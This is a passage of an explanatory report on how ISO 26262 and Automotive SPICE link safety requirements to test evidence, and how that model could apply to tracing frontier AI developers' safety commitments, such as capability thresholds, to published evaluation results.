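# Tracing frontier AI safety commitments to evaluation evidence, on the model of ISO 26262 and Automotive SPICE

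## What trace links and frontier AI safety commitments are

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish promises about how they will handle severe dangers. A typical promise is to check, before release, whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. When the model comes out, the company publishes test results. Readers may want to trace a promise to the relevant test, its result, and the decision the company then took, or to trace a published result back to the promise, if any, that the company was keeping when it ran the test.

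Car makers and their suppliers have to make the same two searches between safety requirements and tests, and they have rules that keep both possible. These rules are mainly in ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, and Automotive SPICE, a model for judging how well a company develops its products. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply them both to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at any given time), so a comparison has to start from the documents from each field.

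OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, is a good test case for tracing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, quotes version 2 of the framework. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. To trace this commitment forward, a reader needs to know which tests OpenAI used to judge whether a given model had reached the threshold, how the model did on them, and what OpenAI then decided.

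Tracing a result back to a commitment can be harder. METR's survey also cites OpenAI's finding that two of its older models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reached a "medium" risk threshold because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has High and Critical thresholds but no medium one. A reader who starts from the o1 result has to find an earlier version to learn what, if anything, "medium" obliged OpenAI to do.

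### Trace links and the gaps they expose

A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. *Traceability Fundamentals*, by Gotel, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, defines this standard term along with the rest of the field's vocabulary. Recording the connection lets someone unfamiliar with the project follow it. Pinheiro's *Requirements Traceability* points out that people cannot remember all such connections on a large system, and that where several teams work on it, they may not even know that a connection exists.

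Pinheiro first gives the textbook definitions. Forward tracing goes from a requirement to the parts of the design or implementation that address it, and backward tracing goes from a requirement to its source, which may be a person, a law or an argument. He then loosens these definitions because people often start somewhere other than the requirement. For example, an engineer with an unexpected test result traces it back to the requirement to make sense of it. The looser usage suits AI commitments. Forward tracing then runs from a commitment to the evidence, backward tracing runs from the evidence to the commitment, and records that support both provide bidirectional traceability. The narrower sense of "backward" is still useful because an AI company's danger thresholds also have sources. They are based on threat models, which are plausible pathways by which a model could lead to catastrophe.

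NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the agency's software projects with guidance attached, makes the project manager record and maintain such links. NASA drops some of them for its lower classes of software, for instance the link from design to code, but the link from requirements to tests is compulsory in every class the rule covers. The guidance recommends a matrix. One for an imaginary power-window controller might look like this:

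| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The window reverses when it meets an obstacle | Rigid bar in the frame, at room temperature and at −20 °C | Reversed both times |
| The window stays still while the child lock is on | None | None |
| None | Motor noise at full speed | 52 decibels |

The child lock requirement has no evidence, and its empty cells show that nobody has checked whether the lock works. The noise measurement has a result, 52 decibels, but no requirement that would show whether it is good or bad. NASA calls an item with no parent an "orphan" and asks the project team to discuss whether it is necessary. If it is, they add the missing requirement. Links need not be one to one, since a requirement may need several tests and a single test may serve several requirements.

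Both gaps have counterparts in AI. A company can promise to test for something and publish no such test. It can also publish a score that isn't tied to any of its thresholds. That may be good research, but readers can't tell what the company would have done if the score had been higher.

A matrix with every cell filled can still mislead. Pinheiro warns that a link between a requirement and a test case does not guarantee that the test case really tests the requirement. The links show which tests a team assigned to a requirement, but somebody has to read and interpret both items to find out whether a test actually tests it, unless the rules for making a link already guarantee that. This agreement in content is called consistency, and it is a separate property from having a link.

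Anthropic's tests of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet illustrate the difference. Anthropic's framework has a threshold, CBRN-3, for a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to METR's survey, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open-source benchmark. One could link the threshold to each of these, but the links alone would not show that the trials with novices come fairly close to what the threshold describes and that a LAB-Bench score is much further from it.

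### ISO 26262 and Automotive SPICE

ISO 26262 is a series of standards on functional safety, which concerns the hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. It adapts an older standard, IEC 61508, to road vehicles. In the first edition, from 2011, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* applied only to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, which includes Part 8 (2018), replaced it and added trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles, but still excludes mopeds.

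Part 8 of ISO 26262 matters most for tracing because it holds the rules on managing safety requirements, configurations, changes and verification. Many of the rules are stricter at higher Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A to D (the highest) and set how rigorous the safety work must be. A company that claims compliance must meet every requirement unless it has shown that the requirement does not apply or has made a reasoned case for departing from it. Someone must then evaluate that case. When a car maker buys a system from suppliers, they comply jointly and agree who is responsible for what.

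ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. This matters for any comparison with AI, because a model that gives a novice good advice about a pathogen is not malfunctioning. The standard's record-keeping may apply to AI more easily than its idea of a hazard.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, as did the guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026). The ballot runs until about 6 January 2027, so in early December it is still open and the 2018 edition remains current. The catalogue entry gives the Part 8 draft the same scope as the 2018 edition, including the same twelve supporting processes, but it does not show how much the clauses have changed.

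Automotive SPICE is a model for assessing the way a company works. It comes from the quality management centre (QMC) of the VDA, the German car industry association, which previewed the latest version in *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (VDA QMC, 2026). The model lists processes, such as software requirements analysis or software verification, with a purpose and expected outcomes for each. An assessor gathers evidence from a real project and rates each process's capability from 0 to 5. At level 0 the process is missing or fails to achieve its purpose, and at level 1 it achieves it. At level 2 the company also plans and monitors the process and controls its work products. Harman (2026), in *Automotive SPICE 4.1*, a presentation from inside the working group that maintains the model, stresses that it does not define a development process, so the company decides how to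 achieve the outcomes.

The first formal release of Automotive SPICE came in 2005, and version 4.0 of October 2023 was a complete revision. The current version is 4.1. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (2026), whose third edition appeared in July, explains how assessors should apply it. Before 4.1 was released, Harman described it as a minor update. One expected change was a correction to the figure showing traceability and consistency and to some of the surrounding text, so what assessors learned about trace links under 4.0 should mostly still hold.

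Version 4 of Automotive SPICE also has processes for machine learning, covering requirements, training and testing. They apply to a learned component within a vehicle's software, whose requirements are derived from those of the surrounding software. A general-purpose language model isn't built as part of a vehicle, so it has no such software requirements from which to derive its own.

A supplier of parts such as steering controllers may face both ISO 26262 and Automotive SPICE. Johansson, Johannessen and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Efficient Functional Safety Audits*, attribute this to separate traditions in functional safety and software quality. Automotive SPICE does not distinguish safety-related software from other software. ISO 26262 requires a formal audit of the safety processes, at least for elements with ASIL C or D requirements, and an evaluation of the safety the product itself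 has achieved. Under ISO 26262, an Automotive SPICE assessment is one possible way to evaluate processes, but it is not sufficient for the audit on its own. Johansson and colleagues describe a Swedish model, SS 7740, that supplies the missing part so that a company can do the assessment and the audit together. Their paper predates version 4 of Automotive SPICE, but nothing in the later changes suggests that Automotive SPICE and ISO 26262 have merged.

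### What AI developers publish

The AI documents are younger and much less uniform. (One company has a foot in each camp: NVIDIA is a core member of the Automotive SPICE working group and also has a published policy on frontier AI risk.)

Many frontier AI safety commitments go back to the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai among them. The signatories promised to publish frameworks on how they would measure the risks of their models. Four more companies have joined since, and the UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025.

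The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which are developers' policies for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. METR also found 12 existing frameworks in its December 2025 survey, compared with 20 Seoul signatories.

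In a framework, the developer usually names a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, and describes the safeguards it will put in place if a model reaches it. To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests or studies of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. By METR's count, nine of the 12 frameworks contain capability thresholds, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Nine cover when or how often the developer will evaluate, and only seven cover drawing out a model's full abilities so that a test does not underestimate them. A reader tracing some companies' commitments forward will therefore find part of the promise missing before reaching a test.

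The wording also varies in firmness. OpenAI's "do not deploy" is among the firmest in these documents. Magic, a developer of coding models, commits to developing detailed evaluations of dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which binds it to very little. All three count as commitments if the word covers any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly. Several of the frameworks may have changed since METR quoted them.

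The evidence is mostly in separate documents from the commitments. A system card is published with a particular model, such as o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and reports its evaluations and safeguards. In a risk report, a developer explains how much danger it thinks its models pose and why. Tracing across these documents is awkward because a framework sets rules for models that do not exist yet, while a system card describes one model at one date, perhaps under a version of the framework that the company has since replaced. In a car project, the people who manage the requirements and the tests also record the links between them. An outside reader of AI documents has the commitments and the evidence, but must work out the links wherever the developer has not published them.

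Most of these practices remain voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code commits signatories to defining measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify.

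## How ISO 26262 links a safety goal to its test evidence

Engineers using ISO 26262 first analyse how a vehicle's electronics could hurt someone. They write a top-level safety requirement for each danger and break it down, layer by layer, until it reaches a circuit or piece of code that somebody can test. In *ATRIUM*, a paper on designing trucks at Scania, Mohan, Roos and colleagues (2017) see this path from vehicle-level hazard to implementation as the standard's strength.

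### From a hazard to a safety goal

Suppose a car has an electric power steering system, in which a motor on the steering column helps the driver turn the wheel. One hazard is unintended steering torque, where a fault causes the motor to turn the wheel without input from the driver and the car swerves.

Engineers rate the hazard in a particular driving situation, such as a two-way road at 80 km/h, on three scales:

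- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). A swerve into oncoming traffic can kill, so it gets S3.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and grades how often the car is in that situation. The usual guide for E4 is more than a tenth of the car's operating time, and driving at speed easily meets it.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and grades how well the driver, or anyone else involved, could avoid the harm. If fewer than 90% of drivers could keep the car under control, the rating is C3.

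ISO 26262 has a lookup table that converts the three ratings into an ASIL, and adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management. *A Structured Validation and Verification Method for Automotive Systems*, by Beckers, Côté and colleagues, explains that the industry's normal quality measures are enough for those hazards. A hazard rated zero on any scale also needs no ASIL. Unintended torque at speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, the only combination that reaches ASIL D.

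Changing one rating can change the ASIL a lot. If the motor were so weak that 99% of drivers could hold the wheel against it, controllability would be C1, the total would be 8 and the ASIL would drop to B. So engineers need to record the reason for each rating as well as the final ASIL.

Exposure is how often the car is on such a road. The motor's failure rate is not part of the rating, because the ASIL is meant to set how hard the engineers must work to prevent or control failures.

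The team then writes a safety goal, SG-1: the steering system must not apply harmful torque that the driver did not request. SG-1 receives ASIL D, the highest ASIL among the situations it covers, which may include milder ones such as parking at walking pace.

### From the safety goal to hardware and software

SG-1 specifies what must not happen, but not how to prevent it. The next layer is the functional safety requirements, which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) defines as implementation-independent safety behaviour or measures. In the steering example, FSR-1 requires any unintended torque to end within 100 ms of the fault, because torque that lasted longer could push the car out of its lane. In ISO 26262, this limit is the fault tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the harm it could cause if nothing intervened. According to Autonomous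 Vehicle International, engineers identify the first safety mechanisms and their time intervals at this stage, before they design the system in detail.

They also choose a safe state. For ordinary power steering, this can be the motor switched off, because the driver can still turn the wheels through the steering column with more effort. A steer-by-wire car has no such mechanical connection, so switching off its steering motor could be as dangerous as the original fault.

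Technical safety requirements then state how the system will meet the functional ones. TSR-1 allows 30 ms to detect a torque fault, and TSR-2 allows another 20 ms to cut the motor's power. The total of 50 ms is well within FSR-1's limit of 100 ms. If someone relaxed TSR-1 to 90 ms, the total would be 110 ms and the design would violate FSR-1. Every link would still be in place, and separate tests of each technical requirement could still pass. To catch the error, someone has to add up the times or test the whole sequence.

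The lowest level consists of the hardware and software safety requirements. Software requirement SSR-1 is to report a fault when two torque sensors, compared every 10 ms, disagree three times in a row. If the fault begins just after a comparison, the third disagreement comes 30 ms later, which is the full time allowed by TSR-1. SSR-2 allows the software 5 ms to send a shut-off command after the fault report, and hardware requirement HSR-1 allows the power electronics 15 ms to disconnect the motor. These add up to the 20 ms allowed by TSR-2.

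Beckers and colleagues give an example from an electronic steering column lock. Safety goal SG01 is to prevent the column from locking while the vehicle is moving. From it they derive ESCL-F-S-Req 01, which allows the column to lock only if the system has valid speed information and the speed is below a set limit. One technical requirement derived from that, ESCL-T-S-Req01000, is that the speed sensor module must send the speed every 20 ms, protected by a checksum. The identifiers show which system a requirement belongs to and which layer it is on.

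A few safety goals can lead to many requirements. A study of a steer-by-wire system for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, produced five safety goals and 81 functional safety requirements, about 16 per goal. That count doesn't include the technical, hardware and software requirements, which are written later.

A derived requirement normally inherits its parent's ASIL. Engineers can sometimes split a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts of the system and give each part a lower ASIL, so an ASIL B requirement under an ASIL D parent isn't necessarily a mistake. But a reader can tell whether it is one only if the engineers recorded the split and their reasons for it.

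The chain usually passes through several companies. In the method that Beckers and colleagues describe, the car maker does the work up to and including the technical safety requirements, then hands those to its suppliers, who derive the hardware and software requirements. The car maker must then check that they did this properly for each technical requirement and collect their test results. Eclipse S-CORE's *ISO 26262*, a page from an open-source vehicle software project, leaves the whole concept phase, including the hazard analysis, to the company that integrates the system. A software supplier may therefore be able to trace a test back only to its customer's requirement. Tracing it further, to the hazard, requires the customer's records too.

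### What Part 8 requires of each requirement

Clause 6 of Part 8 sets rules for safety requirements at every layer. ISO sells the text of the standard, but NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* reproduces parts of it with permission and explains how the company's published software process meets each point.

A safety requirement must be unambiguous, comprehensible, internally consistent, feasible, verifiable, necessary and complete. It should be atomic, meaning that it cannot be split into two independent requirements. It should also leave the implementation open and conform to the applicable industry standards.

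Tracing depends on several of these qualities. "The software shall shut the motor off quickly" is ambiguous and unverifiable, because two engineers could measure the same delay and disagree about whether it was quick. A requirement to detect the fault and warn the driver isn't atomic. If it is linked to one passing test, a reader can't tell whether the test covered the detection, the warning or both.

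For requirements written in ordinary language at ASIL C or D, NVIDIA prescribes a semi-formal notation such as EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a small set of sentence patterns. One pattern would turn SSR-2 into "When the software reports a torque fault, the software shall send the shut-off command within 5 ms." The writer has to name the trigger, what must respond and the response.

Each requirement also needs a unique identifier, a status and an ASIL. With the identifier, a link still works after someone rewords the requirement or moves it to another document. The status shows whether the requirement is in force, so a team can avoid testing one that nobody approved. In NVIDIA's *Unit Requirements in ADS Files*, a requirement starts as "proposed" and becomes "reviewed" when a developer other than its author has inspected it, "approved" when the project manager or safety manager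 agrees, and "confirmed" when the change that introduces it is complete. A requirement that the team later removes becomes "canceled".

Clause 6 then requires links from each safety requirement up to its source, down to the requirements derived from it or the part of the design that implements it, and across to its verification. TSR-1, for example, links up to FSR-1, down to SSR-1 and across to the tests of fault detection.

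ISO 26262 also has rules for the requirements as a set. The requirements must be arranged in a hierarchy and grouped sensibly, they must not contradict one another or repeat information, and the team must be able to change them in a controlled way. Duplicates are a problem for tracing because someone may update one copy and its test but not the other copy.

### From the requirement to the test result

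The link across from a requirement leads to a verification specification, which describes the checks to carry out. The results are in a separate document, the verification report. Clause 9 of Part 8 connects the specification to the report, and both are based on a verification plan.

NVIDIA's *Unit Verification* shows what this involves for a single piece of software. The plan lists the exact file versions to check, the methods, the tools and the pass criteria. It also states what the team will do if it finds something unexpected, and what it must recheck after a change. The specification contains the individual tests. For TSR-1 in the steering example, one test might feed a false signal from one torque sensor into the system and measure the time until the fault report. The test passes if that time is 30 ms or less.

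Engineers have to decide a test's expected result without looking at the code. If they worked it out from the code, any mistake in the code would carry over into the expected result, and the test would pass. Someone other than the author must also review the tests.

The report refers back to the plan and the specification and again gives the exact file versions. NVIDIA also wants it to include the commands the engineers ran, their output, the reviewers' names and a clear statement of whether verification passed. The reviewers use checklists of yes/no questions, and any answer other than an unequivocal "yes" means failure. These details let a later reader tell which version of the software a result belongs to.

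A test of the safety goal itself is likely to involve a whole vehicle. Engineers could trigger a sensor fault on a closed track and see whether the car stays in its lane. Many engineers would call this validation, because it checks whether the car is safe, and would reserve "verification" for checks against a written requirement. Beckers and colleagues find that ISO 26262 doesn't always separate the two clearly, and they use "verification" for both.

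All of this goes into the safety case, which Mohan defines as the argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from the development work satisfies them. Beckers and colleagues call it the key argument for the functional safety assessment and product release.

### Counting links in the steering example

This table puts the illustration together. The hazard, unintended torque, has the identifier H-1, and one link is missing.

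| ID | Requirement | Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG-1 | Apply no harmful torque that the driver did not request | H-1 | T-1 | Pass |
| FSR-1 | End unintended torque within 100 ms | SG-1 | T-2 | Pass |
| TSR-1 | Detect a torque fault within 30 ms | FSR-1 | T-3, T-4 | Both pass |
| TSR-2 | Cut motor power within 20 ms of detection | FSR-1 | T-5 | Pass |
| SSR-1 | Report a fault when two sensors, compared every 10 ms, disagree three times in a row | TSR-1 | T-6 | Pass |
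| SSR-2 | Send the shut-off command within 5 ms of the fault report | TSR-2 | None | None |
| HSR-1 | Disconnect the motor within 15 ms of the command | TSR-2 | T-7 | Pass |
| None | None | None | T-8 | 4 ms |

All seven requirements are rated ASIL D. Two percentages describe how complete the links between requirements and tests are. Forward coverage is the share of requirements with a current passing verification result, which is six of seven, or 86%. Backward coverage is the share of tests linked to a requirement, which is seven of eight, or 88%.

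T-8 measures the delay between the fault report and the shut-off command, which is the delay that SSR-2 limits. An engineer ran the test but forgot to record its link to SSR-2. After a reviewer has read both items and confirmed that they match, the team can add the link. The 4 ms result then passes the 5 ms limit, and both percentages rise to 100%.

The two measures respond to different problems. If T-5 fails while the link is still missing, forward coverage falls to 5/7, or 71%, because TSR-2 no longer has a passing result. Backward coverage stays at 88% because T-5 still traces to a requirement. T-5's link to its requirement also helps engineers investigate the failure. According to NASA's software handbook, they can trace upward from a failed test to find out whether the defect came from an incomplete or unclear requirement.

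A result counts as current only if it applies to the present version of the requirement and the product, so a change to either can lower forward coverage even if no one deletes a link.

Clause 6 requires the links for every safety requirement, so 86% means an open item still has to be dealt with, and neither percentage should be read as a grade. The percentages also give every row the same weight, although a missing result for SG-1 would be much worse than the one for SSR-2, because T-5 has already checked the whole reaction from fault detection to power cut, including the step that SSR-2 describes.

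### NVIDIA's process and what proof can replace

NVIDIA's process is for vehicle software written in the programming language Ada, especially SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for mathematical proof. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, the company developed the first version with AdaCore, which makes Ada tools, and the certification company TÜV SÜD reviewed it. The review doesn't guarantee TÜV SÜD's endorsement, and the published process may differ from the one NVIDIA uses internally. The process covers individual software units, the lowest layer of the chain, up to ASIL D. The architecture and safety analysis have to come from elsewhere.

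In SPARK, a programmer can write a requirement into the code as a contract. A precondition states what must be true when other code calls a routine, and a postcondition states what must be true when the routine finishes. A tool called GNATprove tries to prove that the code meets its contracts for every permitted input, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone chose to try.

For SSR-1 from the steering example, a contract could state that the routine reports a fault after three disagreements in a row. The 10 ms interval is more difficult, since NVIDIA lists timing among the things that may be hard to formalise. One of NVIDIA's own examples, a procedure that must finish within 10 ms, is written as a plain-English comment, which engineers have to check by inspection and testing. The process doesn't allow a single requirement to be part contract and part comment, so the programmer would have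 to split SSR-1 in two.

For requirements without a proof, NVIDIA's *Traceability Model* requires each requirement to link to the parts of the design that together satisfy it. Each unit test must link to at least one requirement or part of the design, which rules out orphan tests like T-8. The model allows a requirement to link to no tests, but the test reviewer must catch such omissions by confirming that the tests linked to each unproved requirement verify everything in it, including behaviour at the limits of the permitted values.

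Requirements that are formally proved need far fewer records. For these, NVIDIA drops the tests, the test specifications and the links from a requirement to the design and code that satisfy it. NVIDIA's *Unit Design* explains that GNATprove verifies whether the formal design constraints are sufficient. If they weren't, the proof would fail, so a manual link would add little.

NVIDIA's chapters differ on whether every proved requirement needs a unique identifier. The chapter on ISO 26262 omits the identifier if only other proved requirements depend on the requirement. The chapter on unit requirements accepts this exception in theory but assigns identifiers to all requirements, because showing that each one qualifies would be too much work. Assigning identifiers to all of them seems safer, since an engineer who later wants to use a requirement in a test or a review will need something to link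 to.

The links up to the source remain because GNATprove can show that code meets a contract, but not that the contract correctly expresses the safety requirement. If a programmer wrote thirty disagreements instead of three into the contract for SSR-1, code that correctly implements thirty would pass the proof. Detection could then take 300 ms, three times the limit for the entire response. To catch such errors, NVIDIA has a second person compare the contracts with the architecture and higher-level requirements behind them.

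Proofs also rest on assumptions. GNATprove can reason only to a limited extent about hardware, such as the value a sensor will return, so programmers sometimes have to insert a statement that the tool accepts without proof. NVIDIA still requires a link from each of these statements to tests of whether it holds in practice.

The process also uses code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. For unproved code at ASIL A, the tests should run every statement. At ASIL D, they should also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. When the tests miss some code, engineers are not allowed to write a test just to reach it, because tests have to come from the requirements and the design. They have to find out why the tests drawn from those sources missed it. The tests may be too thin, the design may have left something out, or the code may do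 something nobody asked for and should be removed. Code coverage can therefore expose an omission in the requirements or design that the traceability links don't show.

### Hazards that never reach the table

Engineers can measure code coverage because they have all the code, but they can't measure coverage of a vehicle's hazards in the same way because nobody has a complete list of them.

If the steering team never considered that the motor could seize and stop the driver from turning the wheel, that hazard would have no safety goal, derived requirements or tests. The table, with its missing link repaired, would still show 100% coverage in both directions. If someone later noticed the hazard and added a safety goal and four derived requirements, forward coverage would drop to 7/12, or 58%, until the team had tested them, even though the team would know more about its product.

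Full coverage therefore supports only part of a safety case as Mohan defines it. If the tests are good, it is evidence that the team has satisfied the requirements it wrote down, but it does not show whether those requirements are complete.

Mohan and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed system architects about what makes early design decisions uncertain. One problem they list is the lack of a systematic method for identifying every way a part can fail. Engineers can reduce the risk of missing a failure by using several methods, and NHTSA's steer-by-wire study used three. In a hazard and operability study, engineers apply prompts such as "too much" or "reversed" to each function. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they consider how each function could fail and what would follow. In systems-theoretic process analysis, they look for unsafe control actions, which can occur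 even when no part has broken. Engineers may find a hazard with one method that they missed with another, but agreement between all three wouldn't prove that the list of hazards was complete.

Trace links can solve a narrower problem. Beckers and colleagues link each functional and technical safety requirement to an entry in a failure analysis or a fault tree, which is a diagram of how failures combine to cause a hazard. Software then looks for any entry or requirement that has no link. This would catch a seized motor that someone had put in the fault tree without writing a requirement for it, but not a failure that nobody had thought of.

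ISO 26262 requires verification of the hazard analysis itself, a step that Beckers and colleagues consider closer to validation. Reviewers have to use their own knowledge of cars and drivers to judge whether the team considered the right situations and failures.

Other hazards are missing because ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A lane-keeping system may misread a road marking and steer towards a barrier even though nothing in it is faulty. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, which fall under the safety of the intended functionality. It was still a draft when Mohan wrote in 2018 and was published as a full standard in 2022.

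## How Automotive SPICE assessors judge trace links, and whether the links help

ISO 26262 requires a company to link each safety requirement to its tests. Automotive SPICE gives an assessor a way to judge how well a project maintains such links for all its requirements, including safety requirements. In Automotive SPICE, the chain of links starts from stakeholder requirements, such as what a car maker orders from a supplier, whereas in ISO 26262 it starts from a hazard.

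### Base practices, ratings and levels

For each process, the model lists base practices, the activities that normally achieve the process's purpose. Software verification (SWE.6) has five: the team specifies verification measures, selects the ones a particular release needs, carries them out, keeps them consistent with the requirements and linked to them, and sends a summary of the results to everyone affected. A verification measure is often a test, but it can also be a review, a simulation or a calculation, such as working out whether a bracket is strong enough.

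Each measure needs pass/fail criteria and a description of the equipment and set-up. The team selects measures according to what the release is for. Software that will only run on a test bench may need fewer measures than software for public roads, so a requirement with no current result isn't necessarily an oversight. The team must still document its selection and make sure it covers enough for that release.

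Assessors compare these practices with what they find in documents, tools and interviews. VDA QMC does not intend the practices as a mandatory checklist. The assessor then rates the process on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| N | Not achieved | Up to 15% |
| P | Partially achieved | Over 15%, up to 50% |
| L | Largely achieved | Over 50%, up to 85% |
| F | Fully achieved | Over 85% |

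These percentages are the assessor's estimate of how far the process achieves its purpose, not a count of links. In the steering example, six of the seven requirements had a passing result. That is 86%, which would be just enough for an F if the rating were a count, but the assessor would want to know which requirement had no result and whether such gaps were common. A process can also have flaws and still get an F, because the definition rules out only significant weaknesses.

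Assessors give these ratings to nine process attributes. Level 1 has one attribute, PA 1.1, which is how far the process achieves its purpose, and the base practices count towards it. Each level from 2 to 5 adds two more. At level 2, the two attributes cover how the project manages the work and its products. At level 3, the project follows a process that the company has defined, at level 4 it controls that process with quantitative data, and at level 5 it keeps improving the process. To reach a level, a process needs at least an L on that level's attributes and an F on every attribute of the lower levels.

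Trace links therefore have more influence than being one of five practices might suggest. Suppose an assessor gives a supplier's software verification an L on PA 1.1 because many of its tests have no link to a requirement. The supplier may plan its testing well and control every document, but the process stays at level 1 because level 2 requires an F on PA 1.1. If the supplier adds the missing links and earns the F, the process rises to level 2 with no other change.

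### Which items need links

The system processes (SYS) cover a whole product, such as a steering system, and the software processes (SWE) cover the software in it. Each layer of requirements or design links to the layer above it, and verification measures link to the layer they check.

| Process | Item | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| SYS.2 | System requirements | Stakeholder requirements |
| SYS.3 | System architecture | System requirements |
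| SWE.1 | Software requirements | System requirements and system architecture |
| SWE.2 | Software architecture | Software requirements |
| SWE.3 | Detailed design | Software architecture and software requirements |
| SWE.3 | Software units | Detailed design |
| SWE.4 | Measures for single units | Software units |
| SWE.5 | Measures for components and their integration | Software architecture and detailed design |
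| SWE.6 | Measures for the complete software | Software requirements |
| SYS.4 | Measures for system integration | System architecture |
| SYS.5 | Measures for the complete system | System requirements |

Every link in the table has to work in both directions, and the contents of the linked items have to agree. Verification results need links to the measures that produced them, but the model doesn't separately require consistency there. No link connects a requirement directly to its result, so a reader goes from the requirement to the measure, where somebody should have checked the content, and then from the measure to the result.

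Where the table gives two destinations, a team doesn't have to record the same connection twice. VDA QMC's notes on SWE.1 and SWE.3 discourage redundant links, which would give the team more links to keep up to date.

Some requirements don't correspond to any part of the architecture, such as a customer's requirement that the supplier follow a certain development process. In that case, the supplier can leave out the link to the architecture, but it still has to verify that it followed the process.

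Another exception concerns validation, where the team checks whether the finished product suits its intended use. A validation measure may come from a law or a type-approval rule. The company can link the measure to the law, but it can't edit the law to add a link back to the measure. VDA QMC accepts a one-way link in that case.

### Verifiability as part of the requirement

Nobody can check whether a test agrees with a requirement if the requirement doesn't state what would count as meeting it. Automotive SPICE used to have a separate base practice for writing these verification criteria, but version 4 does not. In the draft of the new guidelines, VDA QMC explains that a requirement nobody can verify isn't really a requirement, so the criteria belong in its text.

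The separate practice for verification criteria had led to some odd ratings. An assessor could give a team an F for specifying its requirements and an N for verification criteria, which amounts to calling the requirements fully specified but impossible to verify. Some people also thought the practice required a separate document for the criteria.

VDA QMC gives the example of an electronic control unit (ECU), one of the small computers in a car, that receives messages about the vehicle's speed. The requirement "The ECU shall process speed messages" is too vague to verify. The better version requires the ECU to process at least five messages within 1 second, with a tolerance of 0.2 seconds. A tester can tell from this requirement alone that processing five messages in 1.1 seconds passes and taking 1.3 seconds fails.

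The requirement doesn't need to include the test method, the equipment or the preconditions, which belong to the verification processes. The first edition of the guidelines mentioned such details under both requirements and testing, so an assessor could mark a team down twice for one omission. VDA QMC calls this "double punishment" and considers it incompatible with treating the processes as separate.

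### When linked items disagree

Suppose the team links the ECU requirement to a test that sends five messages and measures how long the ECU takes. The required limit is 1.2 seconds, but the engineer who writes the test types 2.1. The ECU takes 1.6 seconds, so it passes the test but violates the requirement.

A traceability matrix would show nothing wrong, and the error would come to light only when somebody compared the two numbers.

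A faulty test is harder to spot when it has the correct time limit but times one message instead of five. Suppose the engineer sends one message and accepts any time up to 1.2 seconds. An ECU that handles messages one after another at 0.5 seconds each would pass, but it would need 2.5 seconds for five. VDA QMC's draft also has a second version of the requirement, split in two, in which the time limit seems to apply to each message rather than to all five. A reviewer with that version in mind could approve the one-message test.

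The central distinction in the guidelines is between links and consistency, and the model's notes on several processes include a warning about it. Traceability and consistency used to be separate base practices. VDA QMC combined them because people found it unclear how to ensure that two pieces of information agree without tracing one to the other.

Because of this combination, a project with many missing links and a project with complete links to badly chosen tests could both get a P on this practice, although they need quite different remedies. Anyone who sees only the ratings couldn't tell which problem a project had, so the assessor's written findings would have to show it.

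### What counts as evidence of consistency

The model lists "information items" that an assessor can look for, and number 13-51 is "consistency evidence". One of its two parts is evidence of the links themselves, which can be links in a tool, hyperlinks, references in the text or a naming convention. For example, calling a test TEST-SSR-2 links it to SSR-2.

The other part is evidence that the contents agree. It can come from people working on both items together, from a revision history that shows somebody corrected one document because of another, or from a comment on a database entry. For the speed messages, a note such as "limit changed from 2.1 to 1.2 s to match requirement" would be good evidence, because it shows that somebody read both items and records what they found.

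The draft guidelines also contain three rules on when an assessor may not lower the rating for this practice.

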